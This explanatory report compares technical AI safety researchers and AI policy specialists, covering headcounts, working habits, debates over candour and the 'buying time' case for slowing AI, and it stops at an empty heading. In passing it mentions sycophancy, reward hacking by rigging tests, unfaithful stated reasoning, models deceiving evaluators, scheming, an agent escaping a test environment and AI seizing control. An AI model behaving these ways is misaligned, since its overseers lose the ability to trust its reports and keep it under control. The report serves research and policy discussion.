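# Technical AI Safety Researchers and AI Policy Specialists: How Each Sees the Other's Work

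## Who are the two communities?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The people who do this work fall roughly into two groups. Technical researchers study AI systems themselves to make them safe. Policy specialists work on the laws, institutions, company rules and international agreements that govern how people build and use those systems. Each group depends on the other to some degree, and members of each hold views, often strong ones, about the value of the other's work. Few people have studied those views directly. Most of what anyone knows about the two communities comes from career guides, forum posts and a handful of surveys, so the source of a claim matters.

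### Technical researchers

Their central problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers don't write out a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, and a model can score well in ways they didn't intend. If the people who rate its answers like agreement, training on their ratings can produce a model that flatters people, which researchers call sycophancy. If a coding model is scored on passing tests, it may learn to rig the tests, which is called reward hacking.

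Technical safety research includes much besides alignment. Some researchers work on interpretability, where they try to work out from a model's internals why it gave a certain output. Others write evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, so that developers and governments can judge its risk. Much of the work is closer to reliability engineering than outsiders might expect. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorted 1,780 safety papers by the risks in their titles and abstracts. The largest group concerned mistakes in how people design and test systems, such as poor modelling choices, overfitting to one dataset and faulty benchmarks. AI that improves itself out of human control was one of the 56 categories.

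In an ordinary week, a researcher might test whether the reasoning a model writes before an answer reflects what produced the answer. On Monday the researcher takes 400 exam questions and adds a hint to each that points to a wrong option. By Wednesday the researcher has counted how often the model chose the hinted option and how often its reasoning mentioned the hint, and the gap between the two looks alarming. On Thursday a colleague points out that nobody has checked how often the model picks those wrong options without a hint. The researcher spends Friday running that control.

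### Policy specialists

AI policy is the set of rules and decisions by which governments and companies steer the development and use of AI. A civil servant in this field might spend most of an ordinary week working out what "serious" means in a draft rule that requires AI developers to report serious incidents. A company lawyer thinks the definition would cover every brief outage, while a think tank analyst thinks it would miss an AI agent that broke out of a test environment without hurting anyone. A campaign group has published a letter calling the whole draft too weak. Another ministry already has authority over cyber incidents and wants to keep it. The civil servant summarizes all this for the minister in a two-page memo, which the minister's office asks to have cut to one page.

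Besides the lawyer and the minister, that story includes people in three other jobs. The civil servant is a policy practitioner, who writes, negotiates or applies AI rules inside a government or a company. The analyst is a governance researcher, who studies which rules, institutions and agreements would make AI safer. The people behind the letter are advocates, whose main job is to persuade officials, companies or the public to adopt a policy.

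AI policy specialists work in different places and need different skills. *AI policy and strategy research*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists the usual employers of governance researchers as think tanks, such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and research nonprofits, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The nonprofit's guide for aspiring practitioners, *AI policy in the US government*, treats political and relationship-building skills as equal in importance to subject knowledge. It also warns that officials may never find out whether a policy they helped enact did any good. Advocates work for campaign groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI.

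In principle, an idea passes from one kind of specialist to the next. Researchers settle on a goal, such as ensuring that governments learn early about dangerous failures. Someone turns the goal into a plan, such as compulsory incident reports, and then into legal wording. Advocates work out whom to ask and when, and practitioners put the result into force. If no minister would support a proposal, it goes back to the researchers, who look for another.

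Career guides list these jobs separately. 80,000 Hours has one entry for governance and policy and another for safety advocacy, and *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates government work from research and from advocacy and lobbying. In conversation, "policy" or "governance" can mean any of the three, which often causes misunderstandings. For example, someone who complains that policy people overstate their case may be thinking of a campaign to halt AI development, while the governance researcher who hears the complaint has spent a year on the wording of a reporting rule.

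### How the field grew

The technical side came first. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates AI safety's emergence as an organised field to the mid-2010s. The field focused first on alignment and drew on the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) collects earlier guesses of about 30 technical researchers in 2017, about 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021.

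Governance research became a named field around 2018. The Centre for the Governance of AI was founded that year and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. The field also stayed small for some time. In 2022, McAleese found about 45 people who listed "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles. In 2025, there were more than 300.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, in November 2022. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* gathered its answers before the release but was written up afterwards, and it says that ChatGPT and the events that followed had "majorly changed the landscape" and opened "various policy windows", moments when officials will consider proposals they would earlier have ignored. In 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments each set up an institute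 to study and test advanced models. The European Union's AI Office followed in 2024. Campaign groups multiplied over the same period, including PauseAI and ControlAI, which both date from 2023.

### How many people are there?

People usually quote McAleese's figures, which are in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each spend half their week on AI safety make one FTE. McAleese estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs for 2022, and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs for 2025.

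Both counts are based on lists of organisations. In 2022 McAleese checked team pages, publications and LinkedIn, asked some staff directly, and gave each organisation a low, middle and high figure. The first range for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, was 5 to 70. In 2025 McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites, and described the final number for each as an intuitive guess. The 2025 list had 70 technical organisations and, at first, 45 non-technical ones.

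Readers on the forums where McAleese posted found both overcounts and undercounts. One argued in 2022 that the non-technical figure should be nearer 55, because several of the institutes did little work on reducing existential risk, which was how McAleese had defined safety work. A member of the Leverhulme Centre's staff thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the governance of very powerful AI. In 2025 a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical group in Berkeley, said it had about 18 FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed. The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, as were academics who work on safety without using the label.

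The largest gap in McAleese's count on the policy side is government officials. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, 25 working on governance at Britain's AI Security Institute and 10 at the institute's American counterpart, but no legislators' aides, no diplomats and almost nobody from ordinary ministries. It also includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic. The "non-technical" category is broader than "policy specialist" because it includes forecasters and grantmakers, and only about 80 of the 489 FTEs on the original list are listed under advocacy.

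The policy side's apparent fivefold growth in three years is therefore hard to take at face value. Some of the growth is real, since about two-fifths of the non-technical FTEs on the 2025 list were at organizations founded in 2023 or later. But the share on the technical side is almost the same, and by McAleese's count that side only doubled. Much of the difference probably comes from a more generous count. The Leverhulme Centre alone went from four or five people to 25. The numbers do show that policy work is no longer a small appendage to technical research, and that both groups are young.

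Nobody appears to have repeated the full count for 2026. The closest equivalent, Olson's (2026) Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only companies. It estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives Olson's figure as roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It places about 200 of them at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25 a few months earlier, 15 technical and 10 in governance. OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired that many safety staff in the interval, so the two counts probably included different jobs. "Safety" at a company can cover anything from alignment research to the moderation of users' posts, and Olson's definition is not public.

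### A different quarrel: safety and ethics

The division between technical researchers and policy specialists is different from the one between "AI safety" and "AI ethics", which has had more news coverage. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. Some researchers working on AI's harms to society objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over the damage that companies were already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, who call the safety–ethics binary false, recount in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* how the exchange brought wide attention to the tension. That dispute is mainly about which harms deserve attention, whereas technical researchers and policy specialists use different tools, often against the same harm. The two divisions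 cut across each other. An ethics researcher may devise a mathematical measure of fairness or draft a rule against discrimination, and when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers, they drew some of the safety papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They found concern about weak governance and opaque systems in both literatures, and the wording of the two has grown more alike over the years, though AI writing tools may account for some of that. This report treats both technical researchers and policy specialists as part of AI safety in the broad sense.

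### People on both sides

The line between technical and policy work has plenty of people standing on it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who made modern machine learning possible, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, a survey of the evidence that the governments at Bletchley commissioned and to whose advisory panel 29 countries nominated members. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, yet on McAleese's 2025 list it has twice as many technical staff as governance staff. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, describes its own work as research, field-building and advocacy. (Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting the people who do the rest.)

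Some work is hard to place. The forum guide to governance careers includes third-party auditing and evaluation among its six kinds of governance work, while McAleese classifies METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that evaluate models, under technical research. Both choices are defensible, because the testers write code and run experiments, but a regulator may need the results. Researchers use the term "technical AI governance" for technical work meant to make it possible to write, check or enforce AI rules.

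The groups also meet, and people move between them. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from LawZero and from MATS, which trains technical researchers, alongside staff of ControlAI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, the Korean government's AI safety institute, Meta and ByteDance. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) includes a new course in Washington for technical people who want to move into policy. Contact is uneven, however. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and found that the technical ones collaborated across disciplines less often than the rest. At least one whole organisation has moved from technical research to advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was among the first to work on alignment. McAleese has listed it as an advocacy group since 2024, the year its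 technical entry ends.

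## How do their methods and working habits differ?

In 1979 the social scientist Nathan Caplan proposed what became known as the two-communities theory to explain why governments made so little use of social science. According to the theory, officials are practical people with an immediate problem to solve, while social scientists care about pure science and esoteric questions. The two groups follow different rules, use different language and get different rewards, so officials can leave a good study unread even though nobody disputes it.

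Caplan wasn't writing about AI, but the theory is a decent first guess about technical researchers and policy specialists. Several of their everyday habits do differ in roughly this way. The guess has problems that come up later, partly because many policy specialists are researchers themselves.

### Evidence, deadlines and rewards

Technical researchers put most trust in results that someone else can reproduce. The researcher with the 400 exam questions reports a gap between two percentages, and anyone with access to the same model can rerun the test. If the control makes the gap disappear, the claim fails, however senior the person who made it. The civil servant with the draft incident rule has no such test. Until some government has tried both, no experiment can settle whether developers will report more failures under a broad definition of "serious" than under a narrow one. So the civil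 servant looks at how similar rules worked in aviation, asks lawyers how a court would interpret the wording, and finds out what the other ministry will accept.

In interviews by Bo and colleagues, a technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers, and a governance researcher complained that the studies AI policy needs don't exist yet. But the complaints don't split strictly by job. A technical researcher at a company called the field's 0-to-100 scores "totally arbitrary", and a governance interviewee dismissed existing trials of how people work with AI as "poorly designed and not controlled".

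Both groups work in a hurry, but their deadlines differ. Technical researchers are racing the next model release. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 Transformer article by Celia Ford, quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in any other field. Policy specialists usually work to dates set by someone else. A consultation closes on Friday, or the minister has to answer a question in parliament tomorrow, and an excellent analysis that arrives late is useless. Between those dates, a file may sit untouched for a year. A technical researcher who sees this delay concludes that government is hopelessly slow. An official who asks for advice and hears "we'll know more in six weeks" may conclude much the same about researchers.

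They also write for different people. Suppose the hint experiment shows that one model, on one kind of question, mentions the hint in a quarter of the cases where the hint changed its answer. Other researchers want the model's version number, the wording of the hints and the margin of error. The minister's two-page memo has room for one sentence about the result, perhaps that developers can't rely on a model's account of its reasoning. The researcher thinks that sentence overstates the result, but after reading it the minister's adviser understands for the first time why the result matters.

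The groups also earn respect differently. Technical researchers gain standing by producing results that others build on, and increasingly they gain it outside journals. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Policy practitioners often go uncredited, because their best work appears in a law or under a minister's name, and an aide who boasts of having changed a bill may lose the chance to change another. Governance researchers are somewhere in between. They sign their reports, but some of their colleagues think reports are the wrong measure of success. The forum essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) implies that even a clever paper achieves little if it doesn't influence officials.

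Disagreement is easier to see on the technical side. Researchers who post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field discusses its work, expect strangers to attack their arguments in the comments, often within a day. Civil servants argue over drafts inside their department, then defend the text it agreed on. Newman, Cherney and Head (2015) ran into this caution when they surveyed Australian officials for *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* Departments wanted to protect their employees' anonymity and wouldn't hand over full contact lists, so managers often distributed the questionnaire themselves.

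### Where the two-communities theory breaks down

Newman and colleagues tested Caplan's theory that officials and academics live in separate communities. Between 2011 and 2013 they surveyed 2,084 Australian public servants and interviewed 126. If the theory were right, few of them should have used academic work. But 61% had drawn on it in at least one document they wrote in the past year, and 58% searched databases of academic literature. Many others valued research little and seldom used it. The sample wasn't random, and officials who like research were probably more willing to answer, so the percentages may be too high. Still, they don't fit the theory well. Newman and colleagues describe a spectrum instead of two communities. They add that "policymakers" were never one group, since politicians want to be re-elected and civil servants want promotion.

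Caplan's division between researchers and officials has further problems when applied to AI safety. A governance researcher at a think tank publishes papers, worries about citations and hopes that officials will read the work, and so belongs on the same side as the technical researcher. The division then falls within the policy world, between analysts and civil servants, and some of what people call a clash between technical and policy cultures is probably the usual frustration researchers have with governments.

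Caplan's theory is also about research that officials ought to use, but much technical work is meant for other people, such as engineers at AI companies. If someone finds a better way to train models not to flatter people, those engineers need to know, but it does little harm if ministers don't. Technical safety researchers are also poor examples of unworldly scholars, because many chose the field to prevent a disaster they expect, possibly soon. They may have the impatience that Caplan would have expected from officials. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't stand around writing papers.

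### A survey of 93 researchers

The best direct evidence on working habits comes from an August 2026 study by Bo and colleagues. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics: 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study how AI affects people, using methods from psychology and social science), 25 people in governance and 10 in normative fields such as philosophy. They also interviewed 17 people. They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but also through social media and searches for well-cited authors. Their main subject was research on human beings, such as interviews, surveys and behavioural experiments, and why the field does so little of it.

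Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than governance researchers did (Z = −3.45, adjusted p = .001). Z is the distance between the two groups' average ranks, measured in standard errors, and a distance that large would rarely arise by chance. The gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers was about the same size. The survey doesn't show why. Technical researchers may be indifferent to other disciplines, or they may need them less, since an interpretability researcher can often finish a project without a lawyer, while someone drafting a rule for AI models soon has to ask how the models work.

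Governance researchers also rated risks as more imminent. Participants rated four possible harms, which were programmers losing their skills, small languages dying out, biased decisions by AI tools, and human extinction. On a five-point scale, governance researchers averaged 2.58 for imminence and technical researchers 2.02, with no reliable difference in how serious they thought the risks were. Bo and colleagues link this to a habit among governance researchers of anticipating risks. But the question asked how likely it was that each harm had *already* appeared, so a simpler explanation is that governance researchers think more of the harm has already happened. The evidence for this difference is also weaker than the evidence on collaboration. When each harm was analysed separately, the two groups differed reliably only over languages. The overall gap comes from pooling the four ratings,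 and the published statistics suggest that the analysis treated each person's four answers as if they came from four different people.

Other results count against the idea of two cultures, though most of them concern only human-subject methods. Of the 93 participants, 77 identified with more than one research area. Technical and governance researchers used human-subject methods in much the same way, except that governance researchers did more qualitative work and technical researchers were keener on experiments. Both groups named lack of time as the biggest obstacle to studying people, and both gave not knowing how to do it an average score of 1.9 out of 4. Sociotechnical researchers, whose main job is studying users, gave it 0.87.

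Only two of the 93 worked in government and seven in industry, so the study is about governance *researchers* and has almost no data on practitioners. People who go to an interdisciplinary conference are also probably more open to other fields than those who don't. Most importantly, Bo and colleagues measured methods and collaboration, not respect for the other group. A technical researcher may admire governance work without ever having a reason to co-author any, and frequent co-authors may privately think each other's fields aren't worth funding.

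### Candour and discretion

The habit that causes the most bad feeling is how much of their real views people state in public. The evidence is mostly forum posts by people with a stake in the argument, so it shows what the positions are but is a poor guide to how many people hold them.

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, described a line of reasoning they said they had met too often, including inside the AI safety community. People who reason this way think it would be great if the race to build human-level AI stopped, but they believe it won't, so they ask for something feasible instead. They expect to be taken less seriously on that request if they say anything that sounds extreme, so they are tactical about what they say, without telling outright lies. Leahy and Alfour condemned this as hiding one's beliefs.

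Some technical researchers assume that governance papers result from this reasoning. When a passage puzzles them, they suspect that the author doesn't believe it and included it to sound respectable or to prepare readers for a later request. Policy specialists also read documents this way, but they do it to government statements, which everybody expects to be partly strategic. The 2025 forum post *Skepticism towards claims about the views of powerful institutions* describes governance practitioners poring over an American executive order to work out whether the words "human flourishing" signalled worry about superintelligence. A technical researcher who has to read a colleague's paper this way feels cheated, since a paper is supposed to say what its author thinks is true.

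The case for discretion about extinction risk is stronger than its critics usually allow. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023) is a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez, who had once agreed with much of Conjecture's complaint and softened after moving to Washington. Jimenez had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after the person brought up extinction. It also takes a long time to explain why an AI might seize control, and longer to connect that to the proposed policy. Someone with twenty minutes will be tempted to talk about terrorists and bioweapons instead, an argument that is true but incomplete and much more closely related to the proposal.

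People have also tried publicity and regretted it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of extinction by AI to a mass audience and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. The same article reports AI policy commentator Anton Leicht's view that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and a vague public sympathy for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

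Policy organisations often want a mainstream image for similar reasons. Some that care mostly about catastrophic AI risk present themselves as ordinary national security think tanks, and many people keep quiet about their ties to effective altruism, the charitable movement that funded much of early AI safety research. The movement's reputation suffered badly in 2022, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of its biggest donors, collapsed in a fraud. Jimenez thought the stigma was only partly fair, and that journalists tended to report only the unflattering facts.

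Habryka objected to people in Washington who recruit friends into important posts and ask them to play down the friendship, but not to people who skip a long explanation. If the practice comes out, Habryka argued, it will be extremely hard to regain anyone's trust, and officials may turn on the whole network because they can't tell who belongs to it. After FTX, the public had a good reason to want to know about such ties. A mainstream image can also defeat its purpose, because officials who believe it have no particular reason to call that think tank when an AI crisis comes, and officials who see through it have a reason to avoid calling.

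Jimenez gave another argument for candour, about tone. Telling an official that AI has "immense potential, but also immense risks" isn't false, but it doesn't convey that the speaker fears everyone may die, so the official has little reason to consider drastic action.

Soares (2025), the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that candour works. He describes a dinner where guests cautiously suggested to an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it might start within three years. Soares also disagreed with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies and that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had wanted the bill to name extinction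 plainly. The friend thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because even the mild version was slightly too controversial. Soares thought the mild version had failed because politicians had never heard what it was for and so took it for ordinary red tape. He admits that the veto is consistent with both explanations and doesn't show which is right.

In newer evidence from Britain, Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign, which speaks openly of extinction and asks for binding regulation. The count is the campaign's own, and backing a campaign commits a politician to much less than voting for a bill. We also don't know how many would have supported a less outspoken group. Still, the fear that lawmakers stop listening as soon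 as anyone mentions extinction now looks exaggerated. Lawmakers may have become more receptive only recently. The friend who worked on SB 1047 was surprised by how many prominent people endorsed Soares's blunt book on the subject in 2025, but still doubted that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

Jimenez's compromise seems about right, which is to answer honestly when asked, not to ask other people to cover for you, and not to feel obliged to raise extinction at the start of every meeting. It suits some jobs better than others. An advocate can say anything the campaign will stand behind, but a civil servant who announces a private view on extinction at a negotiation has misrepresented the ministry. Technical researchers aren't always candid either. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked research before publication,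 mostly for how it would look. Researchers in that position are often as constrained as any official, which is one reason outsiders distrust company research.

### Growing up outside the universities

Many of the technical side's habits come from where it grew. Alignment research started on the fringe. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote it off. So researchers built their own training programmes, found their own donors and published on their own forums. Transformer's article is an account of what that gained them and what it cost. (The magazine's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which by the article's count has put more than $205 million into AI groups since January 2024, so the article is to some extent a view from inside.)

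Speed was the main gain. Researchers can publish as each new model comes out, readers don't hit a paywall, and a post may get detailed criticism within hours. People who already know each other also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said that unknown applicants need vetting but friends don't. Formal peer review may not have added much, because machine learning conferences have so many papers and so few willing reviewers that some reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

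Publishing in forum posts rather than journals reduced outside scrutiny of technical safety research. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Other researchers have compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists hoping to find language in chimpanzees read too much into what they saw. They point out that the papers on scheming come mostly from a small set of overlapping authors, in a close community that has long argued that human-level AI may be near, and they warn of bias and groupthink. According to the publication Transformer, the field also gave up the public trust that universities lend their researchers. That loss probably matters more for policy than for science, because officials, unlike technical researchers,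 usually can't judge an experiment by reading about it. They have to rely on signs such as the journal, the university and the referees, which a forum post doesn't provide.

Geography adds to the problem. The technical field clusters in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers may share offices, houses and partners with people at the companies whose models they worry about. American policy specialists mostly live in Washington. In *Akash's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Akash reports finding it easier to criticise AI companies after spending more time in London and Washington. Akash also suspects that moving in the opposite direction might have been just as eye-opening, in which case the benefit came mostly from leaving a bubble.

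Several readers who replied to Transformer agreed with the article, while one thought most of its criticism was a few years out of date. Another pointed out that most scholars in the MATS training programme publish at a main conference. This reader added that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered academics £15 million in grants and found twice as many projects worth funding as it could afford. The same reader doubted that the criticism applied to governance research, or at least thought it applied much less.

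That may be fair for governance research in the narrow sense, but policy work has been insular in its own way. For years the people who tried to influence AI policy dealt mostly with researchers, executives and the officials they could reach directly, and deliberately left the public out. According to Transformer, this bred distrust on all sides. It quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, described the underlying difficulty in a survey of 17 AI safety experts: outsiders can't easily tell people who quietly gather influence to prevent a catastrophe from people who simply want influence.

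## Does policy buy time for alignment research?

Very powerful AI may arrive before alignment researchers have finished their work. If policy can delay it, policy specialists help those researchers even without reading an alignment paper. The best-known version of this argument is a November 2022 forum post by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on "buying time"*. A few months earlier, they had been urging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. Now they thought 40-60% of alignment researchers should be buying time instead, up from the 20% or so they believed were already doing it.

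People now use the post's argument to defend policy work, but the post contains very little about policy. Larsen and colleagues were addressing technical researchers, and admitted they had had less contact with the governance community and even less practice in thinking about governments. They mostly proposed outreach to AI companies. They thought timelines depended largely on whether the people running and staffing those companies worried about extinction and had something practical to do about it. They expected a worried company with workable options to train fewer giant models, make agreements with its rivals and publish less. One of their examples was PaLM, a Google language model whose developers had published a trick that sped up training by 15%.

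The sequel, *Ways to buy time*, lists the options: conversations with company researchers, demonstrations of models misbehaving, critiques of companies' alignment methods, joint retreats, and help for the companies' own safety teams. None of its headings concerns a government. A commenter called Mau had already pointed out this gap under the first post, noting that the American government has a discretionary budget of about $1.5 trillion and that the leading AI companies are on its territory. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break antitrust law, so even the outreach plan needs some policy. Another reader complained that the three had reinvented "AI governance" under a new name without finding out what the field already knew. The complaint was fair, but the reasoning still applies to policy, because alignment researchers gain the same extra months whether a company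 or a government causes the delay.

### The argument in four parts

The first part of the argument for policy work is the multiplier effect. A person who delays dangerous AI by a year gives every alignment researcher an extra year to work, whereas a person who does alignment research adds only their own work.

Some of the time gained is worth more to alignment research than the rest. Suppose a company is about to release a model that could go on to improve itself, but an evaluation shows the model deceiving its testers, so the company stops and warns its rivals. Larsen and colleagues call the months that follow end time, and they valued it more than time gained earlier for several reasons. The field will be larger by then and will understand the problem better. Researchers will be able to study something close to the system they have to align, instead of guessing at its design. They may also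 have AI assistants, which could make a year of alignment research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. A company that publishes less today also adds time, but that time comes before researchers have the assistants or near-final systems to work with.

Larsen and colleagues also argued from comparative advantage. They believed that alignment research is extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce most of the value, and that the best researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. On this view, a median researcher who buys time gives it to people who can use it much better. They also thought that buying time required different talents, such as communicating clearly and building on other people's ideas, while the hardest alignment problems suit people who can stay confused for months without giving up. One commenter replied that the skills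 they listed for buying time described a good experimental researcher, whom alignment also needs. The commenter also thought their definition of buying time was so broad that nearly half the field already met it.

Finally, they expected side benefits. Outreach might build trust between companies, bring in more alignment researchers, and make companies more willing to accept the alignment tax. An evaluation might also stop a company from releasing a catastrophic model, which would be a greater benefit than the delay.

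All this assumed that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away and that alignment was hard. Someone who thinks companies will solve alignment in the ordinary course of business has little reason to want more time for research.

### How much delay is enough?

In the comments, a reader called Emrik turned the multiplier effect into a formula. Suppose *n* years remain before AI transforms the world, and an average researcher does *x* units of alignment work a year. Someone who does research until the end contributes *x × n*. Someone who spends those years delaying the end by *m* years gives *m* extra years to each of *p* researchers, which is worth *x × m × p*. The *x* cancels, so buying time wins if

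*m × p > n*

McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical researchers in 2022. With that many researchers and ten years left, *m* has to exceed 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days. So a person who works for ten years and delays powerful AI by two weeks does more for alignment than an average researcher does in the same time. Emrik couldn't remember any other sentence changing their mind so much, though they later became less optimistic.

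Linch, another forum user, had the opposite intuition. There were about 300 alignment researchers, but perhaps 30,000 people working on capabilities, or making AI more powerful. Suppose one person spends ten years trying to slow AI and only cancels out the work of one of those 30,000. Progress then slows by one part in 30,000, or about three hours over the ten years. Three extra hours for each of 300 researchers adds up to about five weeks of research, while the person could have done ten years of research instead. On these numbers, buying time produces about a hundredth as much research as doing it directly.

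Emrik answered that the size of the opposition cancels out, because it lowers the odds for direct research as well. Linch had a good reply. Companies will gladly adopt an alignment method that is free and easy to install, however many engineers they employ, but asking people to hold off gets harder with every person whose livelihood depends on going ahead. The one-for-one assumption is also too pessimistic, though. It fits someone who talks a single engineer into resigning, but helping to write a rule on chip exports or persuading a company's board leads to a decision that binds thousands of engineers at once.

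So the dispute is about *m*. Larsen and colleagues had roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time yields 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. If all 300 researchers were equally good, ten years' work would then produce a delay of 18 to 61 days, or 150 to 500 times Linch's three hours. Neither figure rests on data. Larsen and colleagues were already revising theirs, and Linch's was a ratio of two guesses. Measuring *m* would be hard because nobody can observe when the AI would otherwise have arrived. Even the best-known request for a delay, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, didn't get any leading company to stop.

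The formula also doesn't support the post's advice well because it describes one person switching while everyone else carries on, and Larsen and colleagues wanted a large part of the field to move. They thought 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and that 50% should be. In a field of 300, that means going from 240 people to 150. If all of them are equally productive, the remaining 150 need 16 years to do what 240 would have done in ten, so the 90 who left must create six years of delay to make up for the lost research.

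The advice is easier to defend if a few researchers contribute far more than the rest. Suppose 12 of the 240 are each worth 50 ordinary researchers, and all 90 who leave are ordinary. The loss is then much smaller, and about 15 months of delay makes up for it. That is still a lot of delay for 90 people to achieve, and it requires the right ones to leave. Larsen and colleagues thought that 6 to 12 months of trying often showed whether someone had a chance of reaching the top, but they conceded that it was extremely hard to tell which of the best tenth of junior researchers would get there.

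### Early time and spent leads

Mau's other criticism was that "buying time" treats months of very different value as equal. If a day with AI assistants is worth five to ten ordinary days, the 12-day break-even falls to between one and two and a half days. Early delay can even reduce the time available near the end. A careful company with a six-month lead can stop for about six months before losing its lead. If it stops now, it can't stop later, when stopping would be worth more.

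*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of ideas by Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt, covers when a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months should slow down. By default, the company should keep going until its AIs could automate both AI research and safety research, then use most of its lead on a pause, because that is when the AIs speed up safety work most. It should slow down sooner if it can't keep its AIs under control for that long, or if its lead is long enough for two pauses. It should also slow down sooner if its security is poor and its rivals advance mainly by stealing its work, because the rivals would slow down too and it would lose almost none of its lead.

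Even if a pause is best saved for the end, as this advice suggests, policy specialists have to do much of the work of arranging it early. Governments can't inspect each other's data centres without equipment that doesn't exist yet and officials who know how to use it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that secret government data centres become more likely every year.

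Outreach may also waste a lead because it works best on people who are willing to listen, so it could slow the careful companies and let a careless one overtake them. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. The three guessed in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful developers. They replied that some measures, such as outside audits, could apply to newcomers too. They also thought most of the danger came from nobody having a solution to alignment, so they would accept some extra risk of a less careful developer building advanced AI first in return for a better chance of finding a solution. That trade makes less sense if the company that builds it first won't use the solution.

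The objection is weaker against governments, which can bind companies that would never cooperate voluntarily, but it applies again to companies in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between America and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more hopeful about a country acting first. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing one slows the other. How much time an American slowdown would gain therefore depends largely on how much of China's progress would continue during it, which is a factual question.

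### Can bad outreach make things worse?

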